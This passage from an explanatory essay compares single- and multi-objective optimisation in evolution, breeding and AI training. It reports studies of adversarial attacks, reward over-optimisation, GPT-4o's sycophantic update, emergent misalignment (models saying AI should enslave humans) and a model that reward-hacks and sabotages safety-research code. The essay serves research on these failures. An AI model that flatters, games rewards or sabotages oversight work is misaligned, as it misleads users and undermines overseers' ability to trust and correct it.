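The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred skull network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the face symmetrical. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and usually broke its symmetry. One weight in the bred apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas changes to weights in the trained copy mixed up stem, body and colour. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one idea, such as the matching halves of a face, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect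 one another.

The two kinds of network differ in more than whether they had a fixed target. Picbreeder's algorithm starts with small networks and gradually adds to them, and its users probably favoured symmetrical pictures from early on. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that separates some of these factors by using the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters, although bigger networks are not necessarily more fractured.

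The networks are also tiny and unusual. The skull network computes only 24 distinct internal patterns, and its units use functions such as sines and bell curves that make repetition and symmetry easy to draw. However, Kumar and colleagues found similar disorder in trained networks with more conventional units. They also chose which weight changes to illustrate, though they say their choices are representative and have published the full set. Judging whether a change is meaningful still requires looking at pictures, and there are only three.

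The bred networks are also not clearly more robust. If a network's function is to draw one particular skull, a change that opens the skull's mouth is a failure. The bred networks are a better starting point for new pictures, which is closer to the fast adaptation in Clune and colleagues' experiments than to robustness. The Picbreeder comparison is also between a fixed target and no fixed target, so it provides little evidence about adding a second objective.

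Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model could improve by learning either one general method of addition or enough separate ones, and correct answers alone cannot show which it has learned.

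### Several tasks and adversarial inputs

Mao and colleagues most directly tested the claim that more objectives produce robustness. They used adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a network give wrong answers, often too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker with access to the network can find such an alteration by calculating how the loss changes with each pixel and repeatedly adjusting the pixels slightly to raise the loss.

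Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, first gave a theoretical reason to expect that more tasks would help. If a network performs *M* tasks and the attacker wants to spoil them all, the best alteration for one task may do little to the others. Suppose the tasks are equally easy to attack and any two have slopes with a correlation of ρ. The average damage from a small attack is then proportional to

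√((1 + (*M* − 1)ρ) / *M*)

With four unrelated tasks, the damage per task is half what it would be with one. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 79% of the single-task damage, and if the tasks are identical, there is no benefit. This argument does not cover an attacker who targets only one task, who doesn't have to compromise between tasks, so Mao and colleagues tested that case by experiment.

One experiment used photographs of indoor scenes and 11 tasks, such as labelling objects, estimating distances and finding edges. It trained 110 networks, one for each pairing of a main task with one of the ten others. Each network had a shared part and a separate output part for each task. The attacks targeted the main task and changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0–255. In 90 of the 110 pairs, the network did better under attack than one trained on the main task alone, and the average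 improvement over all the pairs was 10.2%. Without an attack, 70 pairs did better, by an average of 4.7%.

The effect depended heavily on which tasks were trained together. One kind of distance estimation did 59% better under attack when trained with object labelling, but 8% worse when trained with predicting how light would shade the scene. The protection was also modest in absolute terms. On street scenes, a strong attack cut a single-task network's object-labelling score from 48.6 to about 10 out of 100, and training on extra tasks recovered about 1.2 points.

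Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 combinations of the same 11 tasks. They confirmed the benefit of extra tasks when they limited the total size of the alteration. Extra tasks did not reliably help when they instead limited the change to each pixel, as Mao and colleagues had, or when they allowed larger alterations. Among bigger networks, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task.

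Ghamizi and colleagues explain this by examining the individual tasks. They prove that the extra vulnerability from adding a task is limited by how easy that task is to attack and by the weakest existing task. When the task weights are equal, this limit does not depend on the number of tasks. In their experiments, adding object labelling caused most of the increase in vulnerability.

The weights may account for part of the disagreement between the studies. Mao and colleagues gave the extra task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, against 1 for the main task, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues began with equal weights. When they switched to weights that earlier researchers had tuned for accuracy, the networks seemed much more robust. They then tried Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its step size as it goes. The table shows how much attacks on object labelling raised its error, relative to the error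 without an attack:

| Network | Standard attack | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Object labelling alone | 82% | 89% |
| With distance estimation, equal weights | 86% | 91% |
| With distance estimation, tuned weights | 52% | 92% |

The tuned weights made the gradients harder for the standard attack to follow but did not make the network harder to fool. Mao and colleagues tried four attacks but not Auto-PGD, so some of their improvement may have the same explanation.

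Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that developers should choose extra tasks that are themselves hard to attack. They found that tests on a small network predict well which combinations will suit a larger one, with a correlation of 0.94. But even the best choice may help little, since against Auto-PGD the best partner for object labelling reduced the increase in error only from 89% to 88%.

Extra tasks look more useful when combined with adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the network to resist them. Adding tasks to this method raised Mao and colleagues' object-labelling score under attack by a further 2.4 points. *GAT* (2023), which also combines them, reports 56.2% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images, higher than eight other forms of adversarial training. In both cases the disturbance is part of the training, as frequent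 mutations were for the digital organisms.

### Special algorithms and weighted sums

Researchers train most multi-task networks on a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. One concern is that the tasks may need opposite changes to the shared parameters. If one task needs a parameter raised by 3 and another needs it lowered by 1, training with equal weights raises it by 2 and the second task gets worse. Researchers have designed many algorithms to reduce such conflicts by calculating a separate gradient for each task and adjusting these gradients, which takes more memory and computing time.

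Two studies in 2022 found that complex algorithms for training a network on several tasks gained little over simpler methods. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added up the tasks' losses and used the standard techniques that stabilise single-task training and stop a network from fitting noise in its data. This matched or beat the complex algorithms in both supervised learning, where the right answers are known, and reinforcement learning. Their analysis suggests that many of these algorithms work partly by limiting how closely a network fits its training data, which simpler techniques also do. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found no improvement beyond what traditional training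 on a weighted average of the losses could achieve.

Weighted sums cannot select the balanced van when it scores 5 on both objectives. These results suggest that such gaps are seldom the main obstacle when training networks on ordinary tasks, although the results concern task performance, not robustness.

Papers continue to report gains from newer algorithms. *Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) describes one that outperformed earlier methods on most tasks and data sets. To overturn the 2022 findings, however, an algorithm has to beat a weighted sum tuned with equal care, not just other specialised algorithms.

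An algorithm that keeps many solutions can cover a wider range of preferences than one that optimises a single weighted sum. In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolved small add-ons for a language model, using Pareto dominance to select for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and kept an archive of add-ons with different strengths. Their method covered 82.5% of the kinds of preference they looked for, against 70.0% for a gradient method, while scores on a standard measure of quality were almost the same, at 75.5% and 75.0%. They attribute the wider coverage to using several objectives and deliberately preserving variety. They cite a mathematical result in which algorithms that rely on Pareto dominance alone take exponentially long to solve a test problem, while algorithms that also reward variety solve it quickly.

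## Language models trained on one reward or several

When a network labels photographs, developers can check its answers against the correct ones. A request for advice has no single correct answer, so developers usually train a language model on scores from a reward model, which predicts people's judgements. Each score is one number, even if those people cared about accuracy, tone and safety.

### From human comparisons to a score

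To build a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a number, gives the two responses scores *r_A* and *r_B*. Training adjusts it so that the formula

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r_A* − *r_B*)))

gives high probability to the choices people made. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the person in fact chose B, training narrows the gap or reverses it.

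Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making it more likely to write high-scoring responses.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers need many human judgements to see when a reward model's score stops tracking what people want, and these are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As the proxy score increased, the gold score rose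 at first and later fell.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the language model. It is the average, over the optimised model's responses, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each response has become more likely. If every response the model gives has become 20 times as likely, the KL divergence is about 3. A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth of ordinary actions has a KL divergence of about 2.3. For best-of-*n* sampling it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

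With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's gold score set to zero, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The table works out the best-of-*n* curve for α = 1 and two invented values of β:

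| Responses to choose from | *d* | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). For β = 0.2, this means choosing from about 1,400 responses. Halving β doubles both the best gold score and the value of *d* at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to *n* = 60,000.

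Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them further. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. In these tests the penalty worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

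Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself, because in the university admissions example it shrank the gains but never reversed them. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for instance, the reward model may have learned that extra length is good without limit.

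Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of checking on the robot and revising its proxy. If α and β stay the same each time, and the distances *d* add up, splitting the training into *k* rounds raises the final gold score by β*d* ln *k*. Gao and colleagues had not tested this prediction, and it must fail for very large *k*.

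The experiment does not measure the effect of errors in the gold model itself. Human judges sometimes prefer a response that only looks right, and a gold model trained on their choices would reproduce that mistake. The measured fall comes from imitating the gold model badly, and any damage from the gold model's own errors would add to it.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If developers have *M* comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain over the original model cannot exceed

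σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. When *K* is the smaller term, the model has not moved far enough to use everything in the comparisons. When the other term is smaller, moving further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Developers should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*, so that doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising *K* by only about 0.7.

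Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As *M* went from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which increases by only 40% over that range. A five-hundredfold increase in data therefore improved the score only modestly. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of one, and both fitted far better than a straight line, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The study selected or reweighted responses that a language model had already written, and the paper names reinforcement learning and real human preferences as the next things to test.

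Better data thus postpones over-optimisation without adding any objective, and so does a larger reward model. Neither removes the peak.

### Several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models to predict the same judgements and score each response by the lowest reward any of them gives it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that conservative combinations like this always reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. In their tests, combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported that such ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble can all make similar errors.

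Reward models can also measure different qualities. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the model's reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety as the true objective. When they maximised either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point. The best pair of values for the two rewards together differed from the two separate proxy points.

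They then compared several ways of using the proxy points as thresholds:

| What training aimed for | Result |
|---|---|
| The highest weighted sum of the rewards, without moving far from the original model | Worse than the best two methods |
| The smallest squared distance from both thresholds, with fixed weights | Worse than the best two methods |
| The highest weighted sum, with neither reward above its threshold | Worse than the best two methods, and less stable |
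| Staying as close as possible to the original model, with both rewards at or above their thresholds | Second best by the end |
| Staying as close as possible to the original model, with both rewards exactly at their thresholds | Best by the end |

The second method is almost exactly the formula that Pihlakas proposed for homeostatic agents. It lost to the best method, which had the same targets but also adjusted its weights during training. When a reward was below its target, its weight rose, and when the reward overshot, the weight could become negative and push it back down. Once the rewards were on target, training kept the model as close to the original as those targets allowed.

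The method also kept its performance better than the weighted sum when training ran three times as long. But it depended on accurate thresholds, since setting them 10% too high or too low gave worse results, as did using the separate turning points instead of the joint ones. Moskovitz and colleagues could find the right thresholds only by repeatedly consulting the stand-in for the true objective, which in practice would mean asking people. They also used only two rewards and no human ratings.

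### Thresholds while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea without retraining the language model. Its method, SITAlign, adjusts the probability of each next word during generation to maximise one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. To show why a threshold might be enough, the researchers generated responses to prompts from a safety data set and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored at least −12 to be harmless, which suggests that raising the score much further would gain little.

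SITAlign used helpfulness as the main reward and set a threshold on harmlessness. GPT-4 compared responses with an alternative and rated SITAlign's at least as good more often than those of the best earlier method for combining rewards, which used a weighted sum. The margin was 22.3%. The result supports using thresholds to get more helpfulness for a given level of safety.

SITAlign provides weaker evidence of robustness because it applies each threshold to an average over possible continuations. If a third of them would score −30 for harmlessness and the rest −3, the average of −12 still meets the threshold. SITAlign also approximates the weights that enforce the thresholds, to save time. It still maximises a proxy for helpfulness, limited only by a penalty for moving away from the original model.

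Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, want stricter limits for privacy, legality and serious safety risks that cannot be traded off against other goals. They wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting values, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the responses fully recognised and handled the difficulty. This points to a weakness in current models, but the test did not compare models trained with strict limits against models trained on weighted sums.

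### An added reward that encouraged flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable response, so this reward could favour flattery. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

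An example with invented scores shows how this can happen in a weighted sum. The main reward gives an honest response 8 and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. The honest response wins when the main reward has all the weight. The flattering one wins once user feedback has more than a third of the weight, because the main reward then makes up less of the total, even though its scores have not changed.

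OpenAI's evaluations and its trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The company did not publish its weights or an experiment that removed the user-feedback reward alone. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and thought that changes that each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. Even so, the developer of a widely used product blamed an extra objective, among other changes, for making its model behave worse.

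### Instructions for several criteria

Objectives can also interfere with each other when nobody changes a model's parameters. Companies often use language models as judges, with written instructions on how to score text. They can use other models to improve those instructions. One model criticises the judge's scores, another turns the criticism into suggested edits, and a third rewrites the instructions.

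In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) optimised the instructions given to language-model judges that score news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured success by the rank correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts. The average correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.305 when they improved the instructions for each criterion in a separate run and kept only rewrites that did not increase the judge's error on a validation set. They tested ten set-ups, most of which handled the four criteria together in some way. Six of the ten never beat the starting instruction, which was simply to rate from 1 to 5.

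They traced part of the problem to the suggested edits. Another language model rated how specifically each set of suggestions addressed a single criterion. The average rating was 9.0 out of 10 when the suggestions covered one criterion at a time and 3.7 when they covered all four. The rewriting model followed vague suggestions as faithfully as specific ones.

Instructions that had been improved separately also interfered with each other when combined. Darshan and Divekar put the best instruction for each of four criteria in one prompt. The average correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below that of the original generic prompt. Relevance improved from 0.168 to 0.257, but consistency dropped from 0.363 to 0.105.

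Combining the criteria at more stages did not always do more harm. One set-up that combined them at every stage improved the correlation by 0.012, while the version that kept them separate at every stage, but still used one prompt, did not improve it. The differences are small, and each comes from three runs. The study measured accuracy on the intended task, so its results concern the accuracy lost by handling several objectives together and do not directly address robustness.

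Gains from tuning for a fixed set of tasks may not carry over to a broader set. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), an automatic method rewrote the instructions of an AI agent that works in a computer terminal. The instructions grew from 5 lines to 103, many of them lessons about particular tasks. The agent's pass rate on the tasks used for tuning rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that included new tasks, it scored 54.5%, against 56.8% with its original instructions.

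That fall may be just one more failed attempt out of 44, since Wang and colleagues ran each task twice and their percentages fit a set of 22 tasks. Another method rejected any change that made the agent worse at tasks it could already do, a rule that works like a separate threshold for each task. It reached 72.7% on the larger set. But the researchers' company makes that method, and a third method without the rule also beat the original agent on the larger set, with 68.2%.

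### Holding two targets for a hundred steps

Pihlakas argued that agents with several targets would avoid extremes. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models would respect such targets when told about them. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, in ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At each step, the model saw its past actions and the separate rewards they had earned, and replied with one or two numbers.

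In the simplest task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting level near 100. It could add to the level but not reduce it, so it had to wait when the level was too high. Each unit it added earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded.

The models often failed when they had two independent levels to control. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both near their targets for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second although it was already too high. By step 100, that level was 227 above its target. On most steps of another run, the model added 5 more units than it had on the step before. At step 99 it added 325 units and gained 325 points for them, but lost about 110,000 because the level was so far from its target.

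Another task had no upper targets. The model could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goods, and each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before. It also lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected 10 units of the first good at every step from step 11 onwards. By the end it had 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. Its last 10 units earned 0.9 points, whereas 10 units of the second good would have earned 6.3, and it was losing 460 points per step because of the imbalance. An explicit instruction to balance the goods improved performance, but failures still occurred.

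In the remaining task, the models harvested a resource that regrew faster when they left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, but GPT-4o mini took too little, often repeating the same short sequence of harvests even when the stock was full.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose inspected the records by hand and do not report overall failure rates, so their examples show that these failures happen but not how often. They liken the pattern to a runaway optimiser, but also suggest that the models were copying their own recent outputs. A language model that has just written 310, 315 and 320 may well write 325 next, whatever the consequences. Another hypothesis is that developers train these models on weighted sums, which often favour extremes, but the experiment did not test this.

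The researchers only described the targets in the instructions and did not train the models on them, so neither explanation counts against homeostatic objectives in training. The results show that an agent told its targets and shown the penalties can still drift away from those targets. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than those of late 2026, which may do better.

### Side effects of narrow training

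Training a language model further on a narrow task, which is called fine-tuning, can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, much as selecting cows for milk also changed their fertility. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o essentially never did.

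Models in two control groups did not become misaligned on these questions. One group was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. All three kinds of training were equally narrow, so narrowness alone cannot explain the result. The misalignment depended on the training examples showing the model harming an unsuspecting user.

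Other narrow data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied between questions, and that they could partly predict the variation from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning.

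Narrow and broad misbehaviour in language models seem to share an internal cause, much as the same genes can affect both traits in a correlated response. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found a single direction in a model's internal activity associated with misalignment. Adding this direction to an ordinary model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model restored normal behaviour.

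*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn broad misalignment because it is easier for the training process to find than misbehaviour confined to one subject. They could produce the confined version by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. A dairy breeder does much the same when adding fertility to the selection index to keep fertility steady. The broad solution was also less sensitive to small changes in the parameters, so in this case a flatter minimum accompanied worse behaviour.

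The comparison has limits. Breeders can calculate the size of a correlated response in advance, but nobody has an equivalent formula for fine-tuning. Correlated responses in livestock usually build up over generations, while emergent misalignment often appears abruptly. Fine-tuning on insecure code also directly taught the model a bad behaviour, whereas breeding for milk selects for a trait that is not bad in itself.

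An Anthropic study from November 2025 is closer to the breeders' situation, because the developers did want what they thought they were rewarding. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they chose because such exploits worked there. Once the model learned to use the exploits, it also became misaligned on tests unrelated to earning the reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and, when asked to work on code for safety research, tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

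The researchers then added ordinary safety training based on human preferences in chat conversations. The model behaved well in similar conversations, but this additional objective left its misalignment as an agent largely unchanged. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the exploits.

Telling the model in its training instructions that exploiting the environment was acceptable also worked. The model still learned to exploit it but mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. As with the security class, the side effects of the same behaviour depended on what the context implied about it. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites later experiments by Dubiński and colleagues that tried this sort of instruction, further harmless training, and mixing in harmless data. All three made models look aligned on general tests, but the misalignment returned on prompts that resembled the original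 training.

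## What natural selection can be said to optimise

Nobody set an objective for natural selection, whereas OpenAI chooses a language model's rewards and USDA publishes the weights in its cattle index. People who cite evolution as a case of single-objective optimisation usually mean that natural selection maximises fitness. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether it does, and about whether it maximises anything.

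### Fitness as a record of selection

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that fitness is not the objective. The argument uses the example of the moth breeder, who let 36 light moths, 36 mixed moths and 8 dark moths reproduce. Suppose each of them contributes 100 eggs or sperm, which carry one copy of the colour gene each:

| Version of the gene | Copies at the start | Copies passed on | Fitness per copy | Share before | Share after |
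|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 | 60% | 67.5% |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 | 40% | 32.5% |

The breeder picked moths that looked pale, without looking at the fitness column. The figures of 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly that choice favoured the light version. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. Whatever a breeder selects has the highest fitness by definition, so Sotala finds it more natural to say that the breeder optimised for lightness than for fitness. The same applies to birds that remove conspicuous moths, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimises for particular traits.

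*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Selection can also start favouring the opposite trait, as it did with England's peppered moths. Sotala gives another example from a textbook. Some bacteria make both a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. While these bacteria are rare, killing their competitors is worth the energy. Once they have taken over, all the survivors are immune, so making the toxin wastes energy and bacteria that make only the antidote spread. When hardly any bacteria make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. The population is then vulnerable to the toxin again, and the cycle restarts.

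Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and gets more of the water and nutrients, so trees replace bushes. But trunks take energy that could have gone into fruit, and trees in a forest shade each other. Suppose that when a share *t* of the plants are trees, each bush leaves 10 − 7*t* seedlings and each tree leaves 12 − 7*t*. A tree always leaves two more seedlings than a bush, so trees take over. The average falls from 10 seedlings when all the plants are bushes to 5 when all are trees.

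### Why some traits spread

A commenter on Sotala's essay accepted most of these facts, and agreed that calling fitness the objective is sloppy shorthand, but objected to treating the birds like the breeder. A breeder could pick light or dark at random and then make sure that moths of that colour left the most offspring. In the wild, chance sets the surroundings instead, and they determine which colour does best. Either colour spreads when it helps moths to survive and reproduce, so the commenter thought survival and reproduction were closer to the real objective than any colour.

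This reply has some force. Someone who knows that birds hunt by sight can predict that soot will favour dark moths and clean air light ones, even though Sotala describes the traits under selection as, in an important sense, chosen at random. The moths' surroundings would not help anyone predict which trait a breeder would choose next. One could even say that natural selection favoured the same trait throughout, a match with the background.

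The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), he explains that there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. He illustrates this with a child's sorting toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the original version, in which balls of various sizes and colours fall through platforms with ever narrower holes. In a simpler version, the holes are round and the marbles are either round or square. Only the round marbles get through, and they all happen to be red, so there is selection of red marbles. But there is selection for roundness, because a round green marble would also have got through and a square red one would not.

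Similarly, when Holstein breeders selected for milk yield, the result was also selection of low fertility. Knowing what a process optimised requires knowing what it selected for, not just which traits spread.

By Sober's definition, there was selection for colour in both the breeder's collection and the sooty woods, because colour caused some moths to leave more offspring. Sotala is therefore right that the target was a trait. The commenter is right that colour mattered in the woods because it affected survival, which it would have done even if nobody had wanted moths of any particular colour.

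Sober's account also explains how the theory can be general when the targets of selection vary so much. Sober's source laws describe the circumstances that create selection for a trait, such as an equal sex ratio. Sober concedes that selection for an equal sex ratio and selection for altruism have little of substance in common. Consequence laws describe what happens to a population when fitness differs, whatever the cause. In physics, gravity and electricity likewise have separate laws, but both kinds of force accelerate objects according to *F* = *ma*. Fitness plays the same role as force, so biologists can treat many kinds of selection with the same mathematics, but they still have to find out what is being favoured in each case.

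Philosophers also disagree about whether selection requires differences in fitness. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler revisits an example of Sober's, given here with invented numbers. Out of 100 animals of type A, disease kills 30 and predators kill 10. Out of 100 of type B, disease kills 10 and predators kill 30. Sixty of each type survive, so their fitness is equal. There is no selection here under a fitness-based definition, but under a trait-based one there is selection for resisting disease and selection for escaping predators, which cancel out. Jeler prefers the trait-based definition because it covers both. Jeler calls fitness a "net" property, one that sums the effects of all an organism's other traits on its reproduction.

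### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The best-known argument that selection maximises fitness is a theorem that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. The theorem is that a population's average fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness. This is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effect of each gene copy an individual carries. For populations with separate generations, the formula is

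increase in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness

It holds exactly for the breeder's moths. The chance of being allowed to breed is 1 for a light moth, 0.75 for a mixed one and 0.5 for a dark one, so each light copy of the gene adds 0.25. The average chance is 0.8 and the variance is 0.03. The formula predicts an increase of 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375, to 0.8375, which is the next generation's actual average if the moths mate at random and the breeder's standards stay the same.

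The trees lowered average fitness, although the theorem seems to imply that natural selection never does so, because a variance cannot be negative. When half the plants are trees, a bush leaves 6.5 seedlings and a tree leaves 8.5. The average is 7.5 and the variance is 1, so if both types breed true, the formula gives an increase of 0.13. Trees go from 50% to 56.7% of the population, which would raise the average to 7.63 if each type still left as many seedlings as before. But the additional shade reduces every plant's output by 0.47 seedlings, and the average falls to 7.17.

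George Price resolved the contradiction in 1972 by reading the theorem as describing only part of the change, the increase that would have occurred if the average effect of each gene had stayed the same. On this reading, the theorem is exactly true for trees as well as moths.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts the mathematics but denies that this part of the change is the part due to natural selection. Selection made trees more common, which brought the shade, so selection caused the loss as well as the gain. The philosopher Samir Okasha had suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes how common each gene is. Birch replies that selection changes how common genes are, so in cases like the trees it cannot act while that environment stays constant. In those cases, the theorem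 does not show where selection leads.

The theorem also doesn't show that fitness reaches a maximum, even where average fitness rises, because a quantity can increase at every step and still stop short of its highest possible value. In nature, environmental changes and harmful mutations also continually cancel the gains.

### When evolution has something to maximise

Even if average fitness can fall, selection might consistently increase something else, such as height or the number of young. In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) worked out when such a quantity exists. They start from ρ(*X*, *E*), the long-run growth rate of a rare type *X* in an environment *E*. This is the growth rate that matters for desert plants with dormant seeds. The environment includes the other members of the species, so *E* depends partly on which type is already common.

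They prove that evolution maximises some fixed quantity if and only if there are two functions, ψ and φ, such that

sign of ρ(*X*, *E*) = sign of [ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*)]

Here ψ gives every type a single score and φ gives every environment a single measure of how favourable it is. A rare type spreads if the two add up to more than zero. Once a population of a common type *Y* has settled, it neither grows nor shrinks, so the environment it creates must have φ = −ψ(*Y*). Another type *X* can therefore invade exactly when ψ(*X*) is greater than ψ(*Y*), so evolution maximises ψ. The types form a single ranking, and which of two types wins never depends on which other types are present.

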